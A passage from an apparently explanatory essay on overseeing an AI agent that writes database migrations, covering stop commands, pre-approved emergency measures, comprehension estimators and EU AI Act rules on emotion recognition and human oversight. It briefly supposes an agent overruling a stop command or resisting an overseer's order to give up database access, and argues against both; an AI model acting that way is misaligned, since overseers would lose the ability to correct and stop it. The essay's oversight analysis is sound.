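Despite that loss, the rule gives some protection against the agent's own mistakes. Suppose the agent has misjudged a whole class of migrations, and only 30% of them are good. Acting is then worth −0.4 per decision and waiting −0.1, so the rule reduces the expected loss by 0.3. The rule is better on average if the chance of such a misjudgement is above 25%. If a bad migration does twice as much harm as a good one does good, waiting is better even when the agent has misjudged nothing (0.18 against 0.10).

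Emergencies are harder, because stopping isn't always the cautious choice. If the agent is halfway through restoring the shop's failed database, a mistaken stop command keeps the shop closed. Stopping a migration that runs in batches can leave half the orders converted. The team could define a safe stop in advance, such as undoing the current batch and then touching nothing else. The definition should include a time limit and leave no room for the agent's judgement, because an agent that could decide it was safer to carry on would have a way around the stop command.

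The team could also approve a few emergency measures in advance, such as blocking all changes to the database if data starts disappearing. The agent could then limit the damage at three in the morning without waiting for an answer. Similarly, people can decide beforehand who may stop a self-driving car, so the rule needn't let the toddler do it. But in some emergencies nobody planned for, obeying a mistaken stop command will cause harm that the agent could have prevented. It may still be better to accept that harm, since an agent that can overrule people in an emergency can also be wrong about what counts as one.

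Pausing to check an overseer's understanding can also undermine her authority. If our developer tells the agent to give up its access to the live database, an agent that first checks whether she understands the consequences is resisting correction. Commands that only restrict the agent should therefore take effect without such a check. Escalating a decision also takes it away from her, so she should know why and be able to object.

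### Monitoring people at work

An estimator might record what our developer reads, asks and gets wrong. If it also uses eye movements or other bodily signals, she may not feel free to refuse, because her employer is asking.

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, from the same month, limits the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, which it defines broadly enough to include eye movements, typing patterns, heartbeats and EEG. The workplace includes virtual spaces, so the ban would also cover a developer working from home.

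Understanding isn't normally considered an emotion, but boredom, interest and confusion are harder to classify. According to the guidelines, a university may track where students look during an online exam, but may not use emotion recognition to infer their interest and attention. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, lists AI that monitors the attention of students or teachers as a banned use. For our developer, the ban probably works out like this:

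| Signal | What the system infers | Likely position under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz answers and written comments | What she understands | Outside it, because text isn't biometric data |
| Eye tracker | Whether she looked at a command | Outside it, like the exam software |
| Eye tracker or webcam | Whether she is interested or attentive | Risky, given the examples from education |
| Webcam or typing patterns | Whether she is frustrated or bored | Probably banned |
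| Eye tracker or EEG | Whether she is tired | Outside it, because fatigue is a physical state |

The boundaries of the ban on inferring emotions are uncertain. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that signs of fatigue can look like emotions, and that it is unclear whether the ban covers systems that infer emotions only as a secondary function. It also notes that the safety exception protects life and health but not property, so an employer couldn't use it to justify monitoring emotions to protect a database.

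Data protection law applies even where the ban doesn't. In 2022, the Hungarian data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings. It called for a separate weighing of interests for employees because they are in a subordinate position.

An estimator can do without most of these signals, which is the best reply to the privacy objection. Bodily signals predict understanding only weakly, and asking the developer about the checkout or logging what appeared on their screen doesn't require a camera. The employer would still have to restrict how managers use the results. The Commission's guidelines allow a call centre to use emotion recognition for staff training if the results don't reach HR staff and can't affect anyone's assessment or promotion. A similar rule would suit comprehension estimates, since a developer who might lose a promotion over a wrong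 answer has a good reason to get the answer from a chatbot.

Tracking what an overseer knows about each topic requires months of records. The system could keep only the probability that she understands each topic and delete the underlying answers and recordings. She should also be able to see and correct these probabilities.

### What EU law says overseers must be able to understand

The AI Act also requires some of what an estimator is meant to support. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply high-risk AI systems in a form that enables overseers to "properly understand" the systems' capacities and limitations, interpret their output and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to override a system, or stop it in a way that leaves it "in a safe state".

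Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to make it possible for overseers to understand a system. It doesn't require anyone to check whether a particular overseer understood a particular decision, so a company could probably comply without quizzes or an estimator. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty concerning automation bias will be hard to enforce, and that the Act puts too much of the responsibility on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias.

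For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This works like an escalation that happens every time, regardless of what the first person understood.

These duties don't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026), an amendment signed on 8 July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies can follow to show compliance were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for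 high-risk systems had appeared by then.

An agent that writes migrations for an online shop probably isn't a high-risk system. But the Act has separate rules for AI used to manage workers, so an estimator that an employer used to evaluate its developers might be high-risk even if the agent isn't.

### Errors that keep affecting the same people

An estimator can be accurate on average and still repeatedly misjudge the same people. A blind developer who uses a screen reader never looks at the code, so eye-tracking data would wrongly suggest that she hasn't read it. Someone with involuntary eye movements may look confused, and someone with dyslexia may take longer to fully understand a migration. A developer who explains the migration in a second language could get a lower score than a colleague who understands it less well.

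Software that monitors students during online exams has already raised this problem. *From data subjects to data suspects* discusses the discriminatory effects of some of these tools and a first preliminary decision on them under Dutch anti-discrimination law.

Averages can hide such errors. Suppose an estimator wrongly flags 10% of the migrations that most developers understand, but 30% of the migrations understood by developers who read in a second language. If one developer in twenty reads in a second language, the overall rate is 11%, which looks fine. But if every developer makes twenty changes in a day and understands them all, most will face about two unnecessary pauses, while the second-language readers will face about six. Under the caution-only rule, the second-language readers' approvals would also take effect less often than their colleagues', although they understand the work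 just as well.

Letting people choose how to show their understanding would help. A developer could answer a yes-or-no question about the checkout instead of writing an explanation, or she could explain the migration in her first language. The system could compare her reading speed only with her own past speed. She should also be able to challenge a low estimate and have a person decide the outcome.

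To check whether the estimator is fair, the company needs sensitive information about who has a disability or reads in a second language. A small team may have only one such developer. If the estimator wrongly flags four of 20 migrations that she understood, its true error rate for her on migrations she understands could easily be either 10% or 30%. Her complaints about unnecessary pauses would probably reveal a problem sooner than the statistics would.
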